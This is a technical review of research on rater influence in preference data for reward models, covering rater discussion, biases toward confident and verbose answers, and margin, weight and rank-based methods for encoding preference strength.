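When raters confer, a persuasive rater can influence other people's labels. Drapeau and colleagues tested the effect of better arguments by showing raters an argument for the opposite answer, written either by an earlier rater or by the researchers. Raters switched 20% of the time after reading another rater's argument and 46% of the time after reading the researchers'. But about the same proportion of switches led to the right answer in both groups.

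The researchers' arguments were therefore more persuasive, but the switches they prompted were no more likely to be correct. Final accuracy was higher with their arguments (80% compared with 71%), perhaps because most switches were improvements in both cases, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers also knew the rules better than the raters, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of good writing from that of expertise.

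Cicero let raters answer each other's arguments. Raters first judged every item alone, then the software paired those who disagreed to discuss it by text chat. On the sentences about where people had lived, discussion raised the average rater's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading a single prewritten argument, as in MicroTalk, raised it by 6.8. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014), with 38 raters in the discussion group and 12 in the other.

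In a second task, based on the word game Codenames, 12 raters looked for the word that best fitted some clues while avoiding others. Discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Accuracy could hardly have risen so high if forceful people had been winning arguments regardless of the answer. But the setup also made correct answers more likely to win. The researchers had checked that each puzzle had one best answer, so a rater who found it could show why it was best. They also paid raters a bonus for holding the correct answer at the end, which gave people a reason to concede.

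The researchers read 185 discussions and classified the reasons raters had for changing their answers.

| Reason for changing | Sentences about where people lived | Word game |
|---|---|---|
| An argument convinced them | 79% | 55% |
| They learned something about the rules | 18% | 17% |
| They agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |

Being convinced by an argument could mean recognising a good reason or giving in to a persistent partner. The experiments didn't measure confidence or personality, so they can't show whether assertive raters won more arguments than their accuracy justified. Raters chatted in pairs by text and could end a discussion at any time, which probably made it harder for either rater to dominate.

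Psychologists have studied confidence in pairs more directly. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which contained an odd pattern. Each person decided alone, and if they disagreed they talked it over and made a joint decision. The results fitted a model in which partners tell each other how sure they are and the surer one prevails. If s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person can detect the pattern, the pair's ability is

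s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two people who each have an ability of s = 1 reach 1.41 together, which is better than either alone. If one partner's ability is 0.3 instead, the pair's ability falls to 0.92, below the better partner's 1. Conferring helps only if the weaker partner is at least about 41% as able as the stronger one. Below that, the pair too often follows the weaker partner, whose confidence comes from a poor impression of what they saw.

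People also find it hard to adjust for differences in ability. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures*, ran a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China. The better member of a pair gave their partner's opinion too much weight, and the worse member gave their partner's too little. This continued even when both could see a running score of who had been right, and when they could earn money by weighting the opinions correctly. Weaker judges can therefore have too much influence without being domineering.

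Assertiveness can also make people look competent. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Anderson and Kilduff had small groups solve mathematics problems. Group members rated people with dominant personalities as more competent, even after the researchers accounted for their actual ability. Dominant people also offered more suggestions, which mattered because 94% of the time groups settled on the first answer anyone proposed. Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that an assertive person can gain influence without judging better. But the groups met face to face, where tone of voice and speed of reply matter more than in a text chat.

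### Conferring about preferences

A discussion may work differently when the question has no right answer. If two raters disagree about whether a houseplant with crowded roots can be repotted in January, one of them can look it up. If they disagree about whether a hedged answer reads better, neither can prove the other wrong, and the discussion may end when one of them loses patience. A developer who looks only at the final labels would see agreement in both cases.

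Some discussion would still be useful, because raters often need to agree on what a word like "helpful" means in their instructions. Agreeing on a meaning can make their labels easier to interpret without changing anyone's taste, but a persuasive rater can also use the discussion to make their own taste the rule.

Discussion can also hide how divided raters were. If six out of ten raters prefer a hedged answer to an unhedged one, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the hedged answer 0.41 higher. If three of the other four change sides after talking, the gap grows to 2.20, and the reward model favors the hedged answer much more strongly even though most raters already preferred it. When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the original split records their preferences more accurately.

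In real feedback projects at OpenAI, raters could confer in shared chat rooms. The company's researchers also answered questions in the InstructGPT room, so the most influential person there may have been a staff member.

A developer can also have someone else review a judgment. In a test by Kutlu and colleagues, one rater judged a web page and copied a supporting passage, then a second rater read the passage and confirmed or changed the judgment. If a developer settled disputed preference labels this way, the reviewer's preferences would decide the outcome, and a rater who could make a good case to the reviewer would have an advantage.

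Independent labelling removes this route to influence, because raters who never communicate can't persuade one another. To be independent, raters must also not see one another's answers. Gadiraju invited the best and worst raters from his logic test to retake it with a chart of everyone's earlier answers beside each question. Scores rose at every level of difficulty. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group retook the test without the chart, but the chart also meant that unsure raters could follow the majority.

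Working independently makes raters less accurate when a question has a right answer, as Cicero's gains show. But each discussion of a sentence took an average of 225 seconds of raters' time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a prewritten argument and reconsidering. The Cicero paper considers argument unnecessary for many tasks, and suggests that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to collect more labels and tolerate some errors.

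A developer could have raters discuss only factual disputes and judge tone and style independently. When raters need to talk, the developer could first record their private judgments, as in Cicero, to see whether the same few people kept persuading the others.

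## Whether raters favour confident and long answers

A reward model can favour confident, wordy answers even when every rater counts equally. In the earlier example, forty decisive raters outweighed sixty hesitant ones, and the flat houseplant answer won 59% of the labels. Suppose instead that all 100 raters mildly prefer flat answers and each picks one 59% of the time. The labels split the same way, and training produces the same score gap of 0.36.

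The two pools need different remedies, though. Halving the weight of the decisive raters' labels would bring the first pool to an even split, but the second pool would stay at 59% whichever raters the developer discounted.

A more confident answer can also be shorter. In the houseplant example, "No. Wait until spring." is more confident than the hedged answer, which is about five times as long.

### Which traits the labels reward

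To find out which traits people's choices favour, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model read pairs of answers and mark which one showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. They then compared those marks with people's choices. Their measure, called strength, works out as

strength = relevance × (2p − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait, and p is how often people chose that answer. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the trait doesn't help predict which answer people choose. If one answer is clearly more confident in half of all pairs, and people choose it 60% of the time, the strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The strength would also be 0.10 if one answer were clearly more confident in every pair and people chose it 55% of the time.

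The researchers applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote. The table shows the five traits that voters favoured most and the five they disfavoured most.

| An answer that… | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| gives more examples | 0.10 |
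| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| admits more limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

These are correlations, and the traits overlap. A longer answer has room for more examples and headings, so the figures can't show whether voters liked the length, the examples or the headings. "Factually correct" is also the AI model's opinion, not the result of a fact check.

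Findeis and colleagues found similar preferences for verbose, confident and factually correct answers in PRISM, where no small group of raters supplied most of the scores. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) scored PRISM's answers on seven traits in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*. The trait that best predicted a high rating combined reasoning and nuance, so raters may value nuance as well as confidence. But the study didn't control for length, and it takes more words to cover several points of view.

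Preferences for length also appear in more specialised data. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of a site for comparing chatbots that search the web preferred longer answers, but less than half as strongly when they only wanted to look up a fact. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer but no safer.

Length can be a sign of quality, especially in law, where a good answer may have to cover exceptions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate the two by regenerating the weaker answer in pairs of legal answers to reverse which answer was longer. Returning raters then judged 300 of these pairs. The study estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the better answers' original advantage over chance. For example, if raters had originally chosen the better answer 80% of the time, length would account for about 20 of the 30 points above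 chance. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

People don't always choose the longer answer. In one set of Chinese comparisons from *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), the answers people chose averaged 437 characters and those they rejected averaged 454. In a separate set that GPT-4o labelled, the chosen answers averaged 458 characters and the rejected ones 394.

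### Experts, non-experts and AI judges

Findeis and colleagues also compared kinds of raters, using a dataset called MultiPref. For each of 10,000 pairs, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had given a judgement, with many different people serving as the experts and non-experts. They split the human labels into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, so the table gives two figures for each human group.

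| An answer that… | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favoured the same traits, but experts favoured them slightly less than non-experts did, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured most of them more than either group. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

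Human experts chose the more verbose answer in a pair about 65.5% of the time, and non-experts chose it about 68.5% of the time. Giving experts more influence would therefore only slightly reduce a reward model's bias towards verbose answers.

The comparison is less informative about confidence, which isn't among these five traits. They had the largest differences between columns, and the smallest of those was 0.06, so experts and non-experts differed by at most that much in how strongly they favoured confidence. The study also didn't measure how articulate or assertive the raters were, which is different from their expertise in a subject.

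In the multilingual data of *PARIKSHA* (2024), people were slightly more biased towards longer answers than AI judges were. AI judges can also react to confidence separately from polish. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed versions of 126 research papers. Its reviews differed greatly between confident and hesitant wording, but there was no detectable difference between native-sounding and non-native-sounding English unless the researchers told the model to weigh style.

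### When reward models like padding more than people do

A reward model can also favour wordiness more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. For length, they told GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then to shorten the result. They compared the two rewrites so that any clumsiness from rewriting would affect both. They made similar pairs for jargon, list formatting, flattery and vagueness.

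Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same answers.

The reward models scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. The gap was about as wide for jargon. People clearly disliked it, choosing the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models were close to evenly split, at 47.5%. People and reward models favoured the version with a list about equally often. There were only around 90 usable pairs per trait, so the human figure for length has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but it is still well below the models' figure.

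This seems to contradict the Chatbot Arena votes, which favoured verbose answers. The likely explanation is that longer answers usually contain more information, whereas these padded answers added very little. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs of answers can predict raters' choices fairly well by rewarding length, but it then rewards padding too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found some support for this in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer used a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the altered pairs, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen was 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models thus seem to have turned modest patterns in the labels into stronger preferences, which could happen without any rater having extra influence.

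However, the people who judged the altered pairs weren't the people who produced the training labels, which weakens the comparison. The researchers judged vagueness themselves. For each of the other traits, participants could make at most three judgments and had to justify each one in writing. Someone who has to explain a choice may notice padding that a rater working through thousands of pairs would miss, so raters in a real project may like padding more than these participants did.

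The researchers reduced the bias without changing any rater's weight, by adding training pairs in which a padded version of a rejected answer lost to the answer people had preferred. Afterwards the reward models chose padded answers about 15 points less often and jargon about 26 points less often, with almost no change in their scores on a general test. But their agreement with people on individual length pairs rose by only 3.4 points, which could be chance, so it is unclear whether they got better at recognising when extra length was useful.

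Reweighting raters wouldn't necessarily remove the bias towards long answers. As long as useful answers tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to favour length from any group of raters.

### How confident wording hides mistakes

Earlier experiments had found that confident wording could make raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

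The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they probably made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues noted that the causation could run in either direction, because people may think a good answer sounds more assertive. Refusals may also have contributed to the correlation, since the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The comparison of factual errors excluded refusals, so refusals can't explain that result.

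In 2022, Anthropic's researchers found a related problem in a reward model, which was confidently wrong in some comparisons between an honest "I don't know" and a polished but misleading answer.

Hosking and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that training can increase assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model whose answers got similar quality scores, but the two models differed in many other ways. Findeis and colleagues later found that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena around April 2025 was more verbose than the public version in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.97). Meta may have tuned it to please voters, but the comparison can't show why the versions differed. The Arena version admitted uncertainty about as often as the public one (−0.03), so a model can become much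 wordier without becoming noticeably less willing to express doubt.

### Whether raters prefer their own manner

If articulate or assertive raters prefer answers written in their own style, giving them extra influence would push a reward model further towards that style. There is little evidence that they have this preference.

The closest result from real preference data concerns rudeness. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a classifier to score PRISM's prompts and answers for toxicity. People generally gave toxic answers lower ratings, but this penalty was smaller when their own prompts were toxic. The reduction was about a third of the average penalty, so people who wrote rudely probably still disliked rudeness, but less than others did. The topic may also explain part of the result, because someone who asks about a slur may get a useful answer that the classifier marks as toxic for repeating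 the word.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that prompts with more reasoning, compassion or toxicity got answers with more of the same. This can make raters seem to prefer their own style when they don't. Suppose long-winded raters receive answers averaging 300 words and terse raters receive answers averaging 150. Even if everyone chose at random, the long-winded raters' chosen answers would be twice as long on average. A fair test has to compare each chosen answer with the one the same person rejected.

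*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people also adapt their style to a chatbot's during a conversation. A rater's first message is therefore a better sample of their own style than a later one.

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people prefer systems with personalities like their own, with mixed results. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment by Ruijten in which dominant people gave higher ratings to a dominant system, and submissive people to a submissive one. This is the closest parallel to assertive raters preferring assertive answers, but the task was ranking restaurants. *Vibe Check* (2025) describes two other experiments. In one, people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented their own. The other found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's personality to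 the user's.

Two experiments on conversational style also disagree. In *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019), Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues at Apple had 20 people try a chatty voice assistant and a terse one. People generally preferred the assistant that matched their own style, but 12 participants were chatty and 14 preferred the chatty assistant, so at least two preferred a style unlike their own. Participants also trusted the assistant more after using a version that mirrored their chattiness, but that version always came last, so they may have just got used to the assistant.

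*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 162 people, in which a chatbot that copied each user's style was less satisfying than one with a fixed style. The copying changed from turn to turn, which may have made the chatbot seem inconsistent. The result therefore doesn't rule out a preference for a steady style that happens to resemble one's own.

People sometimes prefer AI writing to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. Some may have edited it to sound more like themselves, but if people were simply attached to their own style, most would have preferred their original paragraph.

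Skilled writers may have distinctive tastes without favouring a chatbot's polished style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had graduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. The trained readers strongly preferred human writing to prose that AI models had written from ordinary prompts, while the others preferred the AI's prose. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more often. A group like this could have a large effect on a reward model because its labels would rarely cancel out, but it would push the model away from the prose that most readers liked. But literary training is a narrow kind of articulateness, and these readers were judging literary prose, not answers to everyday questions.

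Writing style may help predict which models a person prefers. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 frequent Chatbot Arena voters and predicted each person's ranking of models from the topics and style of their prompts. This reduced the prediction error by 35% with one ranking method and 12% with another, compared with assuming that everyone had the average ranking. But the study tested topic and style only together, so the improvement may have come entirely from topic. It also measured the improvement on just 18 people, after choosing the design that worked best on those same 18. And people's preferences can be predictable even if they don't prefer models that write as they do, as with the personality types discussed earlier.

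No published study appears to have tested whether people who write at length reward length more than others do. PRISM's data would allow it. For each pair of answers, let d be the first answer's length minus the second's, and let w be how much the rater writes compared with the average participant. A researcher could then fit

P(first answer preferred) = σ(a·d + b·w·d)

Here a measures raters' shared preference for longer answers, and b measures how much that preference grows with a rater's own wordiness. A similar formula could test for a preference for confident answers by replacing length with assertiveness, both in the answers and in the rater's first message.

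Even if b is positive, most of the preference for long answers could still come from a taste that all raters share. Suppose articulate raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. If articulate raters supply 20% of the labels, longer answers win 62% of comparisons and score 0.49 higher. If a writing test raises the articulate raters' share to 50%, longer answers win 65% and score 0.62 higher. About four fifths of that 0.62 gap would exist without the writing test.

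## Training on strength of preference and written reasons

A rater who picks the unhedged houseplant answer over the hedged one can usually say how much better it is, and why. Some developers have trained models on these strength ratings and written reasons. Doing so could give more influence to emphatic people, who use the top of a strength scale freely, and to good writers, who explain their choices well.

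### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The weakest mark covered both tiny differences and doubtful judgments, so the scale mixed preference strength with confidence.

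Each mark set the margin for that label. The team tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones on its helpfulness reward model, and measured how often the model scored the rater's chosen answer higher than the other answer.

| Rater's mark | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
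| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins raised accuracy most on the clearest cases, by up to 1.6 points, but by only about half a point overall. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches for testing, so half a point is at most 70 comparisons.

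The large margins gave emphatic raters much more influence than the small ones did, with no gain in overall accuracy. If one rater marks A "significantly better" and another is unsure but leans towards B, the small margins put A ahead by 0.5, which gives it a 62% predicted chance of winning. The large margins put A ahead by 1.5, which raises that chance to 82%.

Touvron and colleagues also found that margins pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The split was sharper with the large margins. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards.

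The results are broken down by strength of preference, not by rater, so they can't show whose preferences gained influence. Strong marks also became rarer during the project, because the models improved and raters found it harder to choose between good answers. A rater who worked mainly in the early weeks would therefore have had larger margins, on average, than an equally emphatic rater who joined later.

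Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. According to Lambert, the team found that it helped less as the amount of data grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar four-level scale, but Meta trained only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better".

The Llama 3 rule could be worse for a cautious rater than Llama 2's margin. With Llama 2's large margins, when two responses have equal scores, a "better" label pushes the scores apart about 1.2 times as hard as a "slightly better" one. Under the Llama 3 rule, a "slightly better" label has no effect, even where a colleague would have chosen "better". However, a rater no longer gains influence by choosing "significantly better" over "better".

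Llama 3's raters could also improve the answer they had chosen, by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. For part of the data, the improved version ranked above the original choice. Like the rewriting tool that Anthropic gave its Upwork raters, this let good writers write the winning answer. But raters who could describe a problem but not fix it could have the model do the rewriting.

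### Counting a strong label three times

A developer can also multiply a label's loss by its strength. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested this at NVIDIA with weights of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

L = −m ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is the weight, so a "much better" label has the same effect as putting that label into the dataset three times. Unlike a margin, a weight can let one label outweigh two opposing ones. A "much better" label outweighs two "slightly better" labels by 3 to 2, and the response it favors ends up 0.41 ahead.

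Wang and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test items in which one answer is supposed to be better. The reward model scored 91.5 without preference strength, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. They picked the best saved version of each model by its RewardBench score, so some of the 1.2-point gain could be luck.

The gain was hard to see in finished language models. The team used all three methods to train models directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the models scored 52.8 without preference strength, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with weights, each give or take nearly 3 points.

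The instructions for this dataset also defined the strength ratings, which left less room for a rater's temperament to affect them. Raters were to use "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of personal taste, and "much better" when, for example, one answer was correct and the other wasn't. If raters followed the instructions, weighting by strength mostly made correctness count more than taste.

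An emphatic rater could still strengthen a judgment that others shared. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result. If a pair had only three raters, and two called A "slightly better" (1) while the third called it "much better" (3), the average would be 1.67, which rounds to 2. The third rater would have doubled the pair's weight.

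But that rater couldn't overrule the others by expressing a strong preference, because the team discarded pairs whose scores were too far apart or averaged close to zero. With three raters, those two rules remove every pair on which the raters disagreed about which answer was better.

### Comparing each rater only with themselves

Margins and weights both assume that "much better" means the same thing whoever says it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid that assumption by comparing a rater's judgments only with other judgments by the same rater. The method has four steps:

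1. Sort the comparisons into groups, such as one group for each rater.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps, each the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, reproduce the ranking.

Every real comparison must rank above the dummy, so every gap must be positive. The reward model therefore learns both which answer the rater preferred and how strongly.

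Suppose a rater clearly prefers one answer about a houseplant and slightly prefers another about a mortgage. If the reward model's score gaps for these two comparisons are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the rater's ranking is

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the dummy, since e⁰ = 1. Gaps of 1 and 0.5 give the ranking a probability of 32%. Swapping them lowers it to 22%, so training favours the larger gap for the clearer preference. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

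Under this method, a rater who emphasises one judgment reduces the weight of another of their own. When the scores are equal, the stronger of two ranked judgments has a gradient of 0.67 and the weaker has 0.17, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary label. If a rater calls everything "clearly better", their judgments can't be ranked by strength, so each can only count as an ordinary label.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, the dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each pair. Its 227 raters marked each preference as clear or slight. They trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

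Ranking by stated strength within each rater improved the score by 0.6 points over ordinary training, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking by how much the four raters agreed improved it by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Response time worked poorly as a measure of preference strength, perhaps because raters also spent time filling in other questions.

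Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that stated strength brought only a small gain because people's reports of their own strength of preference are noisy, and because raters used the two marks unevenly, which limited how many comparisons the method could rank. The comparison also favored agreement between raters, which draws on four people's judgments of each pair. A developer who pays for only one judgment per pair cannot measure agreement.

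The difference matters for emphatic raters, though. When a developer uses agreement, each of the four people counts once, however forcefully they express themselves. This favors whatever most people prefer, because the pairs that divide them get the smallest gaps.

It is less clear how much harm raters' different habits do in practice. In simulations where some raters were much faster than others, comparing response times within each rater worked better than pooling them across raters. The main MultiPref experiment didn't test pooling stated strength across raters, so it can't show whether comparing within each rater also works better when real people label their preferences "clear" or "slight".

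### Whether strong labels are more trustworthy

If strong labels are more reliable than weak ones, they should count for more. Llama 2's results are consistent with this. When trained without a margin, the reward model predicted 79.1% of the "significantly better" choices but only 54.5% of the weakest ones, little better than chance. Touvron and colleagues also found that people agreed more often on pairs with clearly different answers. But some pairs are easier, and anyone would judge them more reliably.

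*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a more direct test. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
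| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |

The 15-point difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of −7 to 37, even before accounting for there being only ten participants. The 59% is also better than it looks, because participants could answer "about the same", which counted as a change of mind. In the full study they chose that option 18% of the time, so someone who chose it at that rate and otherwise answered at random would have repeated their choice only about 41% of the time.

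These figures give a rough idea of how much more a strong label should count. Suppose each person has a lasting favourite in every pair, picks it with some fixed probability, and makes independent errors. Ignoring ties, the 74% repeat rate for "much better" labels means people pick their favourite 85% of the time, and the 59% rate for "slightly better" labels means they pick it 71% of the time. Weighting by log-odds, as in the earlier argument for reliable raters, gives the two labels weights of 1.70 and 0.88, a ratio of about two to one.

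Wang and colleagues used a ratio of three to one. After the retest, the researchers who ran it went further and trained their own reward model on only the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 clear choices. The retest is weak evidence for discarding more than half of the data, because it had only ten people and a wide confidence interval.

The retest also compared strong labels with weak ones, not emphatic raters with cautious ones. It supports trusting a rater's strong judgments more than the same rater's weak ones, as ResponseRank does, but gives no reason to trust raters who often say "much better" more than those who rarely do.

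Other people may also reject a judgment that a rater holds firmly. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with two people judging each pair. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.40 on which answer was better and 0.43 on which was better and by how much.

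Asking raters how strongly they preferred an answer therefore didn't make them agree less, although the combined measure gave partial credit for ratings that were close but not identical. On 13% of the pairs, however, one rater called an answer "much better" while the other preferred the alternative. About 36% of all judgments were "much better", so the other rater disagreed about which answer was better in at least 18% of those cases. Some of these judgments may have been mistakes. Others may have reflected strong tastes that the second rater didn't share, in which case giving them extra weight would favour one person's taste over another's.

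### When the confidence belongs to a model

The confidence in "confidence-weighted" training can come from an AI model, so the method does not necessarily reward confident raters. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), for example, no rater says how sure they are.

The researchers trained a small language model to predict human choices, typically using 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The small model then labelled the remaining pairs, and a larger model learned from those labels. Each pair's weight was

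C = 2 × (σ(score gap) − 0.5)

If the small model gives its preferred answer a 59% chance of winning, the weight is 0.18. At 95%, the weight is 0.90.

In the main comparison, the researchers used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those it gave before training. The trained model's answers won 69.1% of the time on average with confidence weighting, and 65.8% with training on people's own labels for the same pairs. Each result came from a single training run. The judge may also share some of the small model's biases, since it was a reward model too, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean people would prefer the answers.

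A model's confidence is a poor measure of how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI models' choices matched people's moderately well, but their estimates of how much better one answer was had little agreement with people's. A small model may have high confidence about a pair because the pair fits a simple pattern in the labels, such as shorter answers usually winning, even if the people who judged it hardly cared which answer won.

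Confidence weighting can also remove the minority's labels altogether. In the original pool, the forty decisive raters gave flat answers 59% of the labels. If the small model learns only that trait, it will label every new pair in favour of the flat answer, with a weight of 0.18. At first, this pushes the larger model exactly as hard as the people's labels would, since 59% minus 41% is also 18%. With the people's labels, the push stops once the gap reaches 0.36, because the other 41% of labels push the opposite way. The small model's labels all favour the flat answer, so only the other limits on training stop the gap from growing. The larger model can therefore learn to favour flat answers consistently, even though the decisive raters had only a narrow lead and no rater reported any confidence.

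### Learning from raters' explanations

Written reasons could make a reward model more accurate, because a rater's choice of the flat houseplant answer doesn't alone show what they liked about it. If the rater writes "B is right about crowded roots, but A is quicker to read", a model can in principle separate what the rater knows from what they like.

Wang and colleagues tested this with raters' explanations from HelpSteer2-Preference. The explanations averaged about four sentences. They trained language models to read two answers and name the better one. Some models learned to write a rater's explanation before choosing, while others learned only to choose.

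| What the model learned to write | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| The choice alone | 90.0 |
| A sentence stating the preference | 88.4 |
| A full explanation and the preference | 88.1 |
| The same, with one explanation per pair instead of up to three | 86.1 |

The explanations made the models worse overall. Wang and colleagues think a model may learn why one answer beats another more effectively on its own than by imitating people's reasons. An ordinary reward model trained on the choices did better still, scoring 91.5.

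The full explanations lowered the score on mathematics and coding from 90.9 to 84.9, but raised it from 80.0 to 82.2 on the hardest general conversations, which were closest to the training data. The dataset had only about 6,600 pairs, and raters had little guidance on how to write their reasons, so more data or clearer instructions might change the result.

The way the researchers prepared the explanations favoured people who stated a plain verdict. About 7.6% of the explanations had no sentence saying which answer was better, and the researchers left these out of the explanation models' training data because they needed a standard format that software could read. Some of the excluded explanations listed each answer's strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others said the answers were equally good.

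Long explanations may also count for more than short ones. Language-model training commonly averages the loss over all the tokens the model is trained to produce. If a developer does that here, a 200-word explanation gets about four times the weight of a 50-word one, whether or not it is clear.

Written reasons can also leave out what influenced a choice. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to check what the explanations discussed, and it found that 61% mentioned correctness, 24% mentioned length, and only 0.3% mentioned how authoritative or assertive an answer was. Voters on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, tended to choose more confident answers. The guidelines for the HelpSteer2 raters put following the user's instructions first and correctness second, so the raters may have cared less about tone. But an assured tone may also sway people who then give some other reason for their choice.

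### From reasons to rubrics

A rater's explanation usually concerns one pair of answers, but a rubric can apply to thousands of pairs. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "makes no unwarranted assumptions about the user", that an AI judge checks in each answer. If a rater's complaint about needless hedging became a criterion, it could affect every comparison the judge made. The people who write the principles behind AI feedback, such as those in Claude's constitution, already have this kind of influence.

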